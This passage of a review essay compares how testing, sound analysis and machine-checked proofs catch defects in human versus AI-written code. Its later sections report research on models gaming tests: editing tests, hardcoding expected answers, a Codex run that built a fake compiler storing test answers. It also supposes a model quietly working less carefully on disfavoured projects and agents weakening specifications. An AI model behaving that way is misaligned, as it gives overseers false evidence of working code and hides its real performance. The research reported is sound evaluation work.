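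Another limit of random hidden tests is that they protect against the worst author but not the worst user. Suppose the online shop's invoice function goes wrong only when a customer types in a stranger's invoice number, which happens in one ordinary request in a million. A thousand randomly drawn tests will miss the fault 99.9% of the time, but a thief will trigger it on the first attempt by typing in a stranger's number.

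### Analysis that covers every input

A sound analysis never reports that a program is free of a given kind of error when the program contains one. Ordinary analyzers, which look for known patterns, don't guarantee this. A sound analyzer usually computes, for each point in the program, a range that includes every value a variable could have there. Suppose a program reads item i from a list of 16 items, numbered 0 to 15. If the analyzer establishes that i is always between 0 and 15, the read is safe for every input.

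The guarantee covers all programs, so it covers all authors. If an analyzer never wrongly clears a program, the author gains nothing from making a thousand attempts or studying the analyzer's source code. The drawback is false alarms. For example, the analyzer may work out only that i lies between 0 and 20, and it then has to raise a warning even if i never exceeds 15 in practice. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no tool can analyze arbitrary programs and always finish, never miss an error and never raise a false alarm. Designers of sound analyzers accept the false alarms. On a large program, an analysis precise enough to avoid most of them may also take too long to run.

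In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this burden with EVIDENT, a system meant to dismiss false alarms without dismissing any bugs. They studied 200 warnings from two existing detectors about drivers, the code that controls hardware devices, in the version of the Linux kernel that Android phones use. Of these warnings, 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms.

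One of the bugs shows why that is hard. A driver takes a number from the user, rejects anything above 16, and then uses the number to limit a loop that writes to a list of 16 items. The number is a 64-bit integer that can be negative, so −(2³² − 17) passes the check. When the program copies that value into a 32-bit variable, it becomes 17, and the loop writes past the end of the list. The check looks sufficient, and both an earlier AI filter and human reviewers had missed the bug.

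For each warning, EVIDENT has the language model write a small program, called a harness, that sets up just enough of the kernel to run the suspicious code. Frama-C/Eva, a sound analyzer, then examines the harness, and EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva rules out the reported error. The model may leave the bug out of the harness. It could reasonably assume, for example, that the user's number lies between 0 and 16. EVIDENT therefore requires the model to let such inputs take every value their type allows. It also checks that the setup code has not narrowed them, that Eva reaches the suspicious operation, and that the harness has not skipped part of the reported path.

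Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with methods in which a language model makes the final decision, including the earlier filter BugLens and OpenAI's agent Codex. They also ran weakened versions of EVIDENT. All the results below use GPT-5.5.

| Method | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Confirmed bugs dismissed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
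| Codex, told to put avoiding missed bugs first | 123 | 11 |
| EVIDENT, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
| EVIDENT, but the model picks input values and nothing checks the harness | 116 | 9 |

With three other models, EVIDENT dismissed between 78 and 98 false alarms, and again no confirmed bug. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed four real bugs even with the same harnesses and Eva's results, three of them because it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers. EVIDENT's caution left 58 false alarms for people to read. In 22 of these, the code contained the necessary safety check, but Eva could not establish that it was enough. Each warning took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents.

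A sample of 40 is small, and a true miss rate of 7% would still produce no misses about one time in twenty. EVIDENT also only sorts warnings, so it can't catch bugs that the original detectors never flagged. For a worst-case design, the more serious gap is that Eva's guarantee applies to the harness, not to the kernel. Li and colleagues let the driver come from anyone, but they assume that the model writing the harness is trying to do the job properly, and they leave deliberate evasion out of scope.

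### Proofs that a small program can check

A sound analyzer covers the kinds of error its makers designed it to detect. Machine-checked proof extends the same sort of guarantee to any property someone can state in logic. It requires a specification of what the program must do, a proof that the program does it, and a checker that confirms each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. The part of the checker that has to be right, called the kernel, can be small enough for experts to examine closely.

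Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take great skill. If the kernel is correct, it accepts only valid proofs, whether they come from a professor, a language model or a random search. A team doesn't need to know how many attempts the prover made, or what its training rewarded.

In mathematics, for example, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof had 129 pages, and experts took months to verify it. The Lean kernel checks Claude's proof, so people only have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

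The kernel could contain a mistake that a worst-case author might find. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate them. Still, one team can fix a kernel for everyone, which is much easier than examining every author.

For a long time, the obstacle to such proofs was the labour they required. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the landmark 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem ran to about 60,000 lines in Rocq, another proof language. Experts took years to prove that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, meets its specification. In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring such proofs into ordinary programming. In Willison's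 (2025) summary of the argument, AI-written code needs stronger verification, and AI makes the difficult tools for it easier to use.

Much of this had happened within a year. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq. It adds that, in the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

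The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem converted these automatically into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). This holds for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

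The guarantee is much stronger than a fuzz test's, because a fuzz test can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. It applies to the compiled program, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs. But it doesn't cover parts of a library that the test program never reaches, or versions compiled for other processors. It also doesn't show that the library gives right answers. A library that ignored its input and did nothing would satisfy the same specification, unless an assertion in the test ruled that out.

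### When the specification is missing, weak or the author's own

The main objection to this approach is that a proof is only as good as its specification. Wayne, a long-time teacher of the specification language TLA+, writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify!"

The online shop's invoice function shows how a specification can fall short. The team could require that any invoice the function returns belongs to the customer who receives it. This takes one line of logic, and any author's code could be checked against it. But a function that always returned an error would pass, since it never returns an invoice. The team needs a second line requiring that customers can get the invoices they own. If nobody at the shop thinks of ownership, the function can be correctly proved to have some other property and still give customers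 strangers' invoices.

Real specifications have similar gaps. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* quotes one of the main theorems about a compression program verified in Lean, that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. This property is useful, but two functions that left the data unchanged would also have it. The theorem also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles a damaged or malicious file that the compressor didn't produce.

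The objection is most serious when the code's author also writes the specification. If the team fixes a specification S, a correct checker passes only programs that satisfy S. If the author chooses S, it can pick one that every program satisfies, and then any defective program passes. The worst-case miss rate is back at 100%, even though the checker is correct. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the measurements they compile come from other researchers.

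The benchmark SysMoBench measures whether a specification describes the real program. Asked to specify how the database Etcd keeps copies of its data in agreement, Claude wrote a specification that closely followed the textbook algorithm. It passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

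Others concern whether a formal statement means what the person intended. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but produced faithful versions only 60.5% of the time. They also describe a test in which researchers gave models deliberately false claims to translate. One claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable. Every specially trained translation model in that study made silent corrections of this kind, and those best at translating true statements did it most.

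These examples come from mathematics, where a mistranslation may be easier or harder to make than in software. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study of specifications for programs in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code. The model-written specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these faults. The evidence is enough to conclude that a team shouldn't accept a model's specification just because the proof succeeds. It doesn't show that people write better specifications, since these figures include no human comparison.

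Supporters of worst-case checks can reasonably answer that someone other than the author should supply the specification. The fuzz tests for the 123 libraries already existed, so Claude did not choose what to prove. Published standards can also serve as specifications. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its public standard. Translating a standard into logic can introduce errors, however. A specification is often far shorter than the code and its proof, so a person has a better chance of reading all of it.

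Teams can test specifications too. They can try one on programs they know are wrong, and if it accepts them, it is too weak. They can also ask for an example that meets all its conditions, which would have exposed the impossible equation at once. Tolmach and Klaus suggest checking whether a formal model matches the real program by running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Like other testing, this can miss differences. They prefer translating code into a model mechanically, so that fixing a faulty rule corrects every future translation.

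These checks still rely on people's judgement of the author more than the theory suggests. Keles says that when researchers called seL4 or CompCert, a compiler for C, "formally verified", readers assumed that the proved properties were worth proving. The work was so hard, and reputations depended on it so heavily, that nobody expected a trivial theorem. Other experts also reviewed and built on these systems, and still found bugs. Now that a model can produce proofs in bulk, the label alone is weak evidence. Keles wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software verified.

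Even a faultless specification covers only some kinds of defect. If those kinds make up a share c of an author's defects, and the check catches all of them, the overall miss rate is 1 − c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memory errors make up 40% of a person's defects but only 10% of a model's. A proof that rules out every memory error then misses 60% of the person's defects and 90% of the model's. A check can therefore catch every defect of the kinds it covers, whoever the author is, and still leave very different shares of each author's defects for other checks to catch.

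## Do AI-written defects differ from human ones where it matters?

Test suites also depend on authors making mostly the kinds of mistake that tests catch. Teams rarely state this assumption, but testing researchers began stating it in the late 1970s, when nearly every author was human.

### What testing theory assumes about the author

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, dealt with the gap between passing tests and being correct by adding a condition about the author. They looked for a set of test inputs such that any program that gives the right answer on all of them, and is not "pathological", is right everywhere. A program is not pathological if it was written by a competent programmer who understood the task well. Under the competent programmer hypothesis, such a programmer's mistakes still leave the program "close" to a correct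 one, so tests have to rule out only the faulty programs near a correct one, rather than every possible faulty program.

A second assumption, the coupling effect, is that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward observed and named this effect in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978).

The two assumptions justify mutation testing, a way of grading a test suite. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and reruns the tests. Each altered program is called a mutant, and the suite's score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. If real faults are small, or behave like small ones, a suite that catches the artificial faults should also catch the real ones.

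Mutation testing can miss a check that was never written, such as the ownership check in the online shop's invoice function. The function's two tests might catch every mutant, and it would still give customers strangers' invoices, because mutation only alters existing code. The condition that the author understands the task well wasn't met, since the author took the task to be fetching any invoice rather than one of the customer's own.

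Even for human mistakes, the assumptions hold only in part. *LLMorpheus* (2024) cites earlier research in which test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) measured how many mutants are coupled to a real bug, meaning roughly that they make tests fail in the same way. The share was 23.5% to 47.3% for four older tools and up to 52.0% for mutants written by language models. Security faults are harder to imitate. In a study of 45 known vulnerabilities that *LLMorpheus* describes, only 1.17% of the mutants that tests could detect closely matched a vulnerability.

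Models fit the hypothesis in some ways. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) cites research finding that code-completion models reproduce the simple one-statement bugs that people make. Tests that catch a person's slip should catch the same slip from a model. A misread request is a harder case, because the result may be close to a correct program for some other task. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a poll of 34 practitioners and researchers who found misunderstandings harder to fix than other faults in model-written code. The survey also notes that misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases resemble mistakes that developers make. The hypothesis therefore fails in much the same way for people and models, but how often it fails for each is an open question.

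### When a different mix raises the miss rate

An author's miss rate is an average over kinds of defect. If a share s₁(a) of author a's defects is of kind 1, and the check misses a share m₁ of that kind, and so on for the other kinds, then

m(a) = s₁(a)·m₁ + s₂(a)·m₂ + … + sₙ(a)·mₙ.

The same check can miss a larger share of one author's defects than of another's if the two make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a check misses 10% of undefined names, 40% of boundary mistakes (such as counting one item too many) and 80% of omitted permission checks. If an author's defects are 50% undefined names, 30% boundary mistakes and 20% omitted permission checks, the overall miss rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.33. For an author whose defects split 20/30/50, it is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.54.

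Two authors can have very different defects without any such gap. If one mostly leaves names undefined and the other mostly leaves brackets unclosed, and the check catches both equally well, the difference doesn't matter. An author with a worse mix may also make fewer defects in total. In the example, the second author gets fewer defects past the check than the first if its rate of defective submissions, p, is less than about 61% of the first author's, because 0.33 / 0.54 is 0.61.

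Selection on the check instead raises the miss rate within each kind of defect. An author with the first author's 50/30/20 mix might make up to three attempts at each task and submit the first that passes. If all three attempts have the same kind of defect and their chances of passing are independent, a defect of kind k gets through with probability 1 − (1 − mₖ)³. The three miss rates rise from 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.27, 0.78 and 0.99, and the overall rate rises to 0.57. That is close to the 0.54 that the different mix produced, so a team can't tell from the overall rate which problem it has.

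The remedy depends on the cause. Suppose the team adds tests for permissions, and the check now misses only 20% of missing permission checks.

| Author | Miss rate, original check | Miss rate, improved check |
|---|---|---|
| Mix 50/30/20, one attempt | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Mix 20/30/50, one attempt | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Mix 50/30/20, up to three attempts | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The new tests nearly remove the gap between the two mixes, and the team can apply them to all code without knowing who wrote it. The author with three attempts is still more than twice as likely as the first author to get a defect through, because it can also retry against the new tests. Retrying stops helping only when the check never misses, as with a sound analysis and the errors it covers. Where a check can miss defects, the team needs evidence that the author hasn't optimised against, such as held-out tests or users' reports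 of failures.

The two effects can be hard to tell apart, since a model that learns to make only the boundary mistakes that tests don't reach has also changed its mix of boundary mistakes. One way to separate them is to improve the check and see which defects still get through. An author with a fixed habit will keep making the same mistakes, which the check now catches. If the author is selecting for mistakes that the check misses, its surviving defects will shift to those the new check doesn't catch.

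### The same functions from people and from models

The largest direct comparisons compare human and model versions of the same functions. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) covers 507,044 tasks, each with one human-written Python or Java function and three model versions. The human functions came from 16,928 public GitHub repositories. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder worked from a short description of what each function should do and its opening line, while ChatGPT's versions came from an existing dataset. Cotroneo and colleagues then ran Pylint on the Python code, PMD on the Java code, and the security analyzer Semgrep on both.

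| Author | Python functions with a defect warning | Java functions with a defect warning | Python functions with a security warning | Java functions with a security warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.5% | 34.3% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 38.7% | 35.3% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 69.9% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 27.2% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

The models differ from each other at least as much as they differ from people. Qwen's code had more defect warnings than human code in Python and fewer in Java, while DeepSeek's had twice as many as human code in Java. Knowing that an AI wrote a function therefore doesn't help much in predicting how many ordinary defect warnings it will have. Security warnings were more consistent, with each model having a higher share of functions with them than people did in both languages, although Qwen's share in Python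 was only slightly higher.

The kinds of warning differ too. Nearly half of the warnings about human Python code were for using parts of a class that its author had marked as internal, which programmers often do on purpose. The models tended to write functions with arguments (input values) that were never used. Pylint reported about 27,000 unused arguments in the human code, 33,000 in ChatGPT's, 112,000 in DeepSeek's and 213,000 in Qwen's.

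An unused argument is often harmless, but sometimes it shows that the function ignores something it should use. If the shop's invoice function took the customer's identity as an argument but never used it, the unused-argument warning would point directly to the missing ownership check.

Cotroneo and colleagues counted 2,243 security warnings for command injection in human Python code and 13,419 in ChatGPT's. In command injection, outside input can end up in an instruction to the operating system. People did worse at handling exceptional conditions, which drew 13,157 warnings in their code and 1,539 in ChatGPT's. A security scanner tuned to one of these profiles would not suit the other very well.

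In September 2026 the same group, Improta and colleagues, extended the work to C, adding 280,518 functions for a total of 787,562. Their Python and Java counts are the same as in the earlier study, so only the C results are new evidence. For C they used gpt-oss-20B, a model with openly available weights, as the OpenAI model.

In C, unlike in the other two languages, human code had the most high-severity security warnings, with 13,565, compared with 11,491 for DeepSeek, 6,580 for Qwen and 5,941 for Gpt-oss. The main reason was that human code had more warnings than any of the three models' code about buffer overflow, which means writing past the end of a block of memory. The models' code had more warnings about race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order in which events occur.

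The models' C functions were also shorter, averaging about 11 lines against 26 for people's. Per 1,000 lines, people and Qwen both had roughly 2 high-severity warnings, gpt-oss had 1.5 and DeepSeek had more than 5. Whether it is fairer to compare warnings per function or per line depends on why the models' code is shorter. If it does the same job in fewer lines, the count per function is fairer. Improta and colleagues think the models more likely left things out, including error handling and edge cases. If so, part of the models' advantage in C comes from having written less of the program.

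### What changes with a newer model

The ChatGPT versions in these studies date from April 2023, and the other models are also well behind the current ones. Improta and colleagues therefore tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 tasks. They drew these from a benchmark of tasks on which code from at least two of the older models had triggered several warnings, with at least one kind of warning in common.

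Much of the earlier difference had disappeared. Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C. They drew 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human versions, with a similar mix of types. The older models' unused arguments and half-empty classes therefore look like traits of particular models, which later training can remove. A team that had rewritten its checks to catch them might now be checking for a problem its current model doesn't have.

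Claude's code still had security warnings more often than human code, with at least one on 30.2% of the tasks compared with 22.7%. The gap was widest in Python, at 28.0% compared with 15.5%, and high-severity warnings there affected 7.5% of Claude's functions and 1.5% of the human ones. Claude's Python code had 26 command-injection warnings, compared with 8 in the human code, and its C code had 18 race-condition warnings, compared with 9. In Java, the difference in security warnings was small enough that it could be due to chance.

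The choice of tasks biases this comparison somewhat against Claude. The benchmark collects tasks that models got wrong, without selecting for tasks that people got wrong, so a model that shares some tendencies with its predecessors will look worse there than on ordinary work. Claude also had only one attempt at each function, with no instruction to write secure code and no chance to run an analyzer and fix what it reported. The result is reasonable evidence that one difference from human code, a larger share of injection faults in Python, persisted across several generations of models, but the size of the gap in everyday use could be quite different.

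### AI-written changes in real projects

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined code that developers had added to real projects. It covered 302,579 commits, or saved changes, that carried a trace of one of five AI assistants, in 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The study ran Pylint, Semgrep and the JavaScript and TypeScript analyzer ESLint on the code before and after each commit, and counted a problem as new only if it was on a line the commit had changed.

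About 9% of the AI-written commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Another 6.0% were correctness problems and 4.7% were security problems. The commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Of the problems that could be tracked over time, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

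Most of the correctness problems, 23,856 of 28,931, were names that the code used without defining. In one case, the coding agent Devin added a call to the web-scraping tool Firecrawl that passed a value named "cache" that wasn't defined there. The code would crash whenever it reached that line, and a maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Pylint can report this kind of error, so the weakness was in how the project used its checks. A rule requiring a clean Pylint report would have stopped the fault, whoever made it.

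Liu and colleagues have no human comparison group because, they explain, many developers use AI without leaving a trace, so commits without a label are not reliably human. Their figures therefore cover the problems that AI-written commits introduce, but can't show whether people's commits introduce fewer. The five assistants again differed, with problems in 7.5% of GitHub Copilot's commits and 14.8% of Gemini's, though developers may use these tools for different kinds of work.

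### Why counting warnings can mislead

All three studies count what analyzers report, so they don't measure how many defects analyzers miss, or which kinds. If the invented check from earlier is an analyzer and each author makes 100 defects, it reports 67 of the first author's and 46 of the second's. A researcher who counts warnings would conclude that the second author writes cleaner code, when in fact the analyzer missed 54 of that author's defects and only 33 of the first author's. The warnings also misrepresent the mix of defects, because missing permission checks make up half of the second author's defects but only 22% of the warnings about them.

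Cotroneo et al. and Improta et al. also did not test whether the functions work as described, because no tests exist for hundreds of thousands of functions from unrelated projects. An analyzer can therefore find no defects in a function that is cleanly written but does the wrong thing, or in one that does almost nothing. DeepSeek returned no code for 19,612 of the Python tasks. Later evidence on how often analyzers miss insecure AI-written code suggests that the gap between reported and actual defects is large.

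The human code also had the advantage of coming from published projects, where colleagues and users had probably already found some of its faults. The models' versions were first drafts, written without access to the rest of the program. A fairer comparison would use first drafts from both, or merged code from both.

Studies that ran the code report different problems. Gao and colleagues reviewed 126 studies from December 2021 to June 2026, of which 39% found bugs by running programs, 35% used static analysis and 28% had people read the code. Functional bugs, where a program runs but does the wrong thing or fails at its task, appeared in 83% of the studies, and most of those studies reported logic errors. Analyzers are generally poor at finding logic errors because they have no information about what the program is meant to do. However, the survey counts the studies that mention each kind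 of bug, not the bugs themselves, so its percentages can't be used as the shares in the formula. It also leaves out studies mainly about security.

Most of this research doesn't cover errors that never reach a commit. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) examined the full working record of a 21,000-line Python tool whose code was written entirely by Claude. In 14.3% of the steps in which Claude generated code, the code contained an error that the project's tests, also written by Claude, caught before the work was saved. Tests can evidently catch many of a model's mistakes, but this is only one project, and it can't show how many errors the same tests missed. There is also no human figure for comparison, since programmers don't usually record the mistakes they fix before anyone sees them.

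To fill in the formula, researchers would have to find defects by some means other than the check they are studying, such as much stronger tests or failures in use, and then count how many defects of each kind the check had missed for each author. None of these studies does that. They do make it likely that models and people produce different mixes of defects, most clearly in security. But they don't measure whether a typical project's checks miss a larger share of models' defects than of people's, and the answer probably varies by model.

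### Package names that do not exist

Gao and colleagues conclude that people also make most of the kinds of bugs that models make. They single out hallucination as the exception. A model hallucinates when it writes something plausible that has no basis in fact, such as code that uses a function, a setting or a whole package that doesn't exist. A package is ready-made software that a program downloads from a public registry.

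In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the packages they recommended existed. On average, the share that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. The researchers then took a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same invented name appeared in all ten runs.

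People mistype package names, but they rarely invent the same plausible name repeatedly, as AI models can. An invented package normally fails to install, so even the simplest automated check catches the error. Repetition makes the error a security problem because someone else can notice the name and register a package under it. The installation then succeeds, and the program runs a stranger's code. The check goes from missing almost none of these defects to missing almost all of them, although neither the author nor the check has changed.

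The models in that study are old, and current ones can look up a package before recommending it, so the rates are probably lower today. The remedy is also the same whoever wrote the code. A project can accept new packages only from an approved list, or have someone examine each one before its first use, and either would stop a name that a person mistyped as well as one that a model invented. In the formula, invented packages are a difference in mix, which a better check for everyone can deal with.

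### Quality that depends on what the work is for

The competent programmer hypothesis assumes that the author is trying to write a correct program. That assumption would fail if a model worked less carefully, without saying so, when told that the work served one purpose rather than another. In an invented example, 10% of a model's changes are defective when it works on routine features, but 30% are defective when it does equally difficult coding for a project whose purpose its training has taught it to avoid.

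Neither Cotroneo and colleagues nor Improta and colleagues could have seen such a pattern, because they gave the models only each function's description and opening line, without saying what the work was for. Liu and colleagues sorted commits by assistant and kind of problem, but not by the purpose of the work.

People also sometimes put less care into work they dislike or disapprove of. Such behaviour would still differ from a slip, because it would vary with the purpose of a task even when the coding was the same. An author's past record would then be less useful. In the formula, the shares s₁(a), s₂(a) and so on, and the rate p of defective submissions, would depend on the purpose of the work as well as on the author. A team that had measured the model in this example on routine features would expect about 10 defective changes per hundred but get about 30 on the other project.

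A test that ignores the author also ignores the stated purpose, and it fails unfinished work whatever the reason, if it covers the missing part. Judging the author by track record is riskier here, unless the record includes similar work.

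## Do models pass tests without doing the task?

Faulty code can pass its tests because a model tried to pass them instead of doing the task (reward hacking), or because an honest attempt at the task happened to pass. Both harm customers, but a team needs to know which is more common before it can choose a remedy.

### How wrong code passes without intent

The earlier example of an author with 20 attempts is one case of a general formula. If a wrong attempt passes the tests with probability e, the chance that at least one of k independent wrong attempts passes is

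1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

With e = 0.02 and k = 50, this is about 64%, even if the author knows nothing about the tests and isn't trying to mislead anyone.

Most authors also get some attempts right. Let c be the chance that an attempt is correct, and suppose correct attempts always pass. The chance that the first attempt to pass is a wrong one is then

(1 − c)e / (c + (1 − c)e).

With e = 0.02, this is 2% when the author gets half its attempts right, 66% when it gets one in a hundred right, and 100% when it can't do the task at all. The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Extra attempts do harm by turning visible failures into false passes on tasks the author can't do. Retrying is therefore fairly safe on tasks within the author's ability and most dangerous on tasks beyond it.

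Both formulas treat attempts as independent, but a real author may learn from error messages or fail fifty times by repeating the same mistake.

### When a test contradicts the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models tasks on which c is zero. It draws on 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix a reported problem in a real Python project. It uses a model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written task. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that demands a different answer to the same input. For the online shop, the description might require an error for an unknown invoice number while the altered test expects a file. No honest solution can pass, so a model's pass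 rate measures how often it cheats.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and had up to ten submissions with feedback. Their instructions were to leave the tests unchanged, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. In these 2025 results, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting ones, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Pass rates were much lower on contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

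The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which a team can undo by restoring the originals. GPT-5 and o3 often wrote code that treated the tests as special cases, and that code would become part of the product.

Repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. If each submission had an independent 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would have produced a rate of 98%. Whether a model cheated therefore depended much more on the model and the task than on the number of tries. Models also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard tasks, perhaps because finding a shortcut takes some understanding of the code.

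ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when it can't satisfy both the instructions and the tests, but not how often that happens in ordinary work. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) also point out in *EVILGENIE* that a user would arguably want the model to correct a wrong test if nobody has forbidden it.

Gabor and colleagues mostly used problems that a model could solve honestly. They gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with ten minutes for each and full access to most of the tests. In November 2025, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 hardcoded answers to particular tests on 0.7% of the 145 well-specified problems, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, but it altered the testing script on one problem, although its solution was correct anyway.

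Claude Code also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on 20.7% of these problems, compared with 0.7% for Codex. One program solved small cases correctly and returned zero for all large ones. The researchers count such solutions as misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since they may be a model's best effort at a problem it can't solve.

On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hardcoded expected answers on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the contrast is large and fits the high rates in ImpossibleBench. A faulty test can therefore both block good code and lead a model to write code just to pass the test.

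How often a model games its score also depends on the tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which o3 did so in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. A rate from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model will do this in a team's own work.

### What held-out tests catch

EvilGenie also compared three ways of catching such behaviour. Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of each problem's tests (up to ten), checked for edits to the testing files, and had language models judge the finished code. People then reviewed the cases that any of these methods flagged.

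Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacking and three were heuristic solutions. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Another three heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, passed the held-out tests as well. GPT-5, as a judge, caught every known case of reward hacking on the well-specified problems and raised one false alarm, so the held-out tests added little.

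This evidence for judges is limited because the comparison contained only 12 confirmed cases among 308 submissions, and the researchers checked only some of the submissions that no method had flagged. Contest solutions are also short, and judges may catch less cheating in longer code. In ImpossibleBench, Claude models acting as judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks.

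The held-out tests in EvilGenie were weak because there were at most ten per problem, drawn at random from the same pool as the visible tests. A program that fails in 5% of cases passes ten random tests about 60% of the time. If the whole pool lacks a certain kind of case, the held-out tests also lack it.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used held-out tests of a different kind. Their 30 tasks ask an agent to build a whole program, from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests try each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. In the database task, for example, visible tests separately join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. If s is the share of tests passed, the gap is

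Δ = s(visible) − s(held-out).

The experiments, from the first half of 2026, used Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and several other models. Nearly all of them scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Claude Code's scores on the held-out tests were 43 to 48 points lower, whichever of three methods guided its repeated attempts. The gap also grew with program size, measured by the lines of code in a reference solution. For each tenfold increase in size, the gap's 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

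In one run, Codex had to build a C compiler, and an outer program chose which version to keep based on its visible test score. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version merely stored the answers to the visible tests, and passed 97% of those but none of the held-out ones. Codex produced the fake compiler, but the outer program kept it over the real one because selection used only the visible scores.

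Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, individual features worked but didn't share the information they needed to work together. One database with this flaw passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, and Zhao and colleagues do not consider the flaw deliberate.

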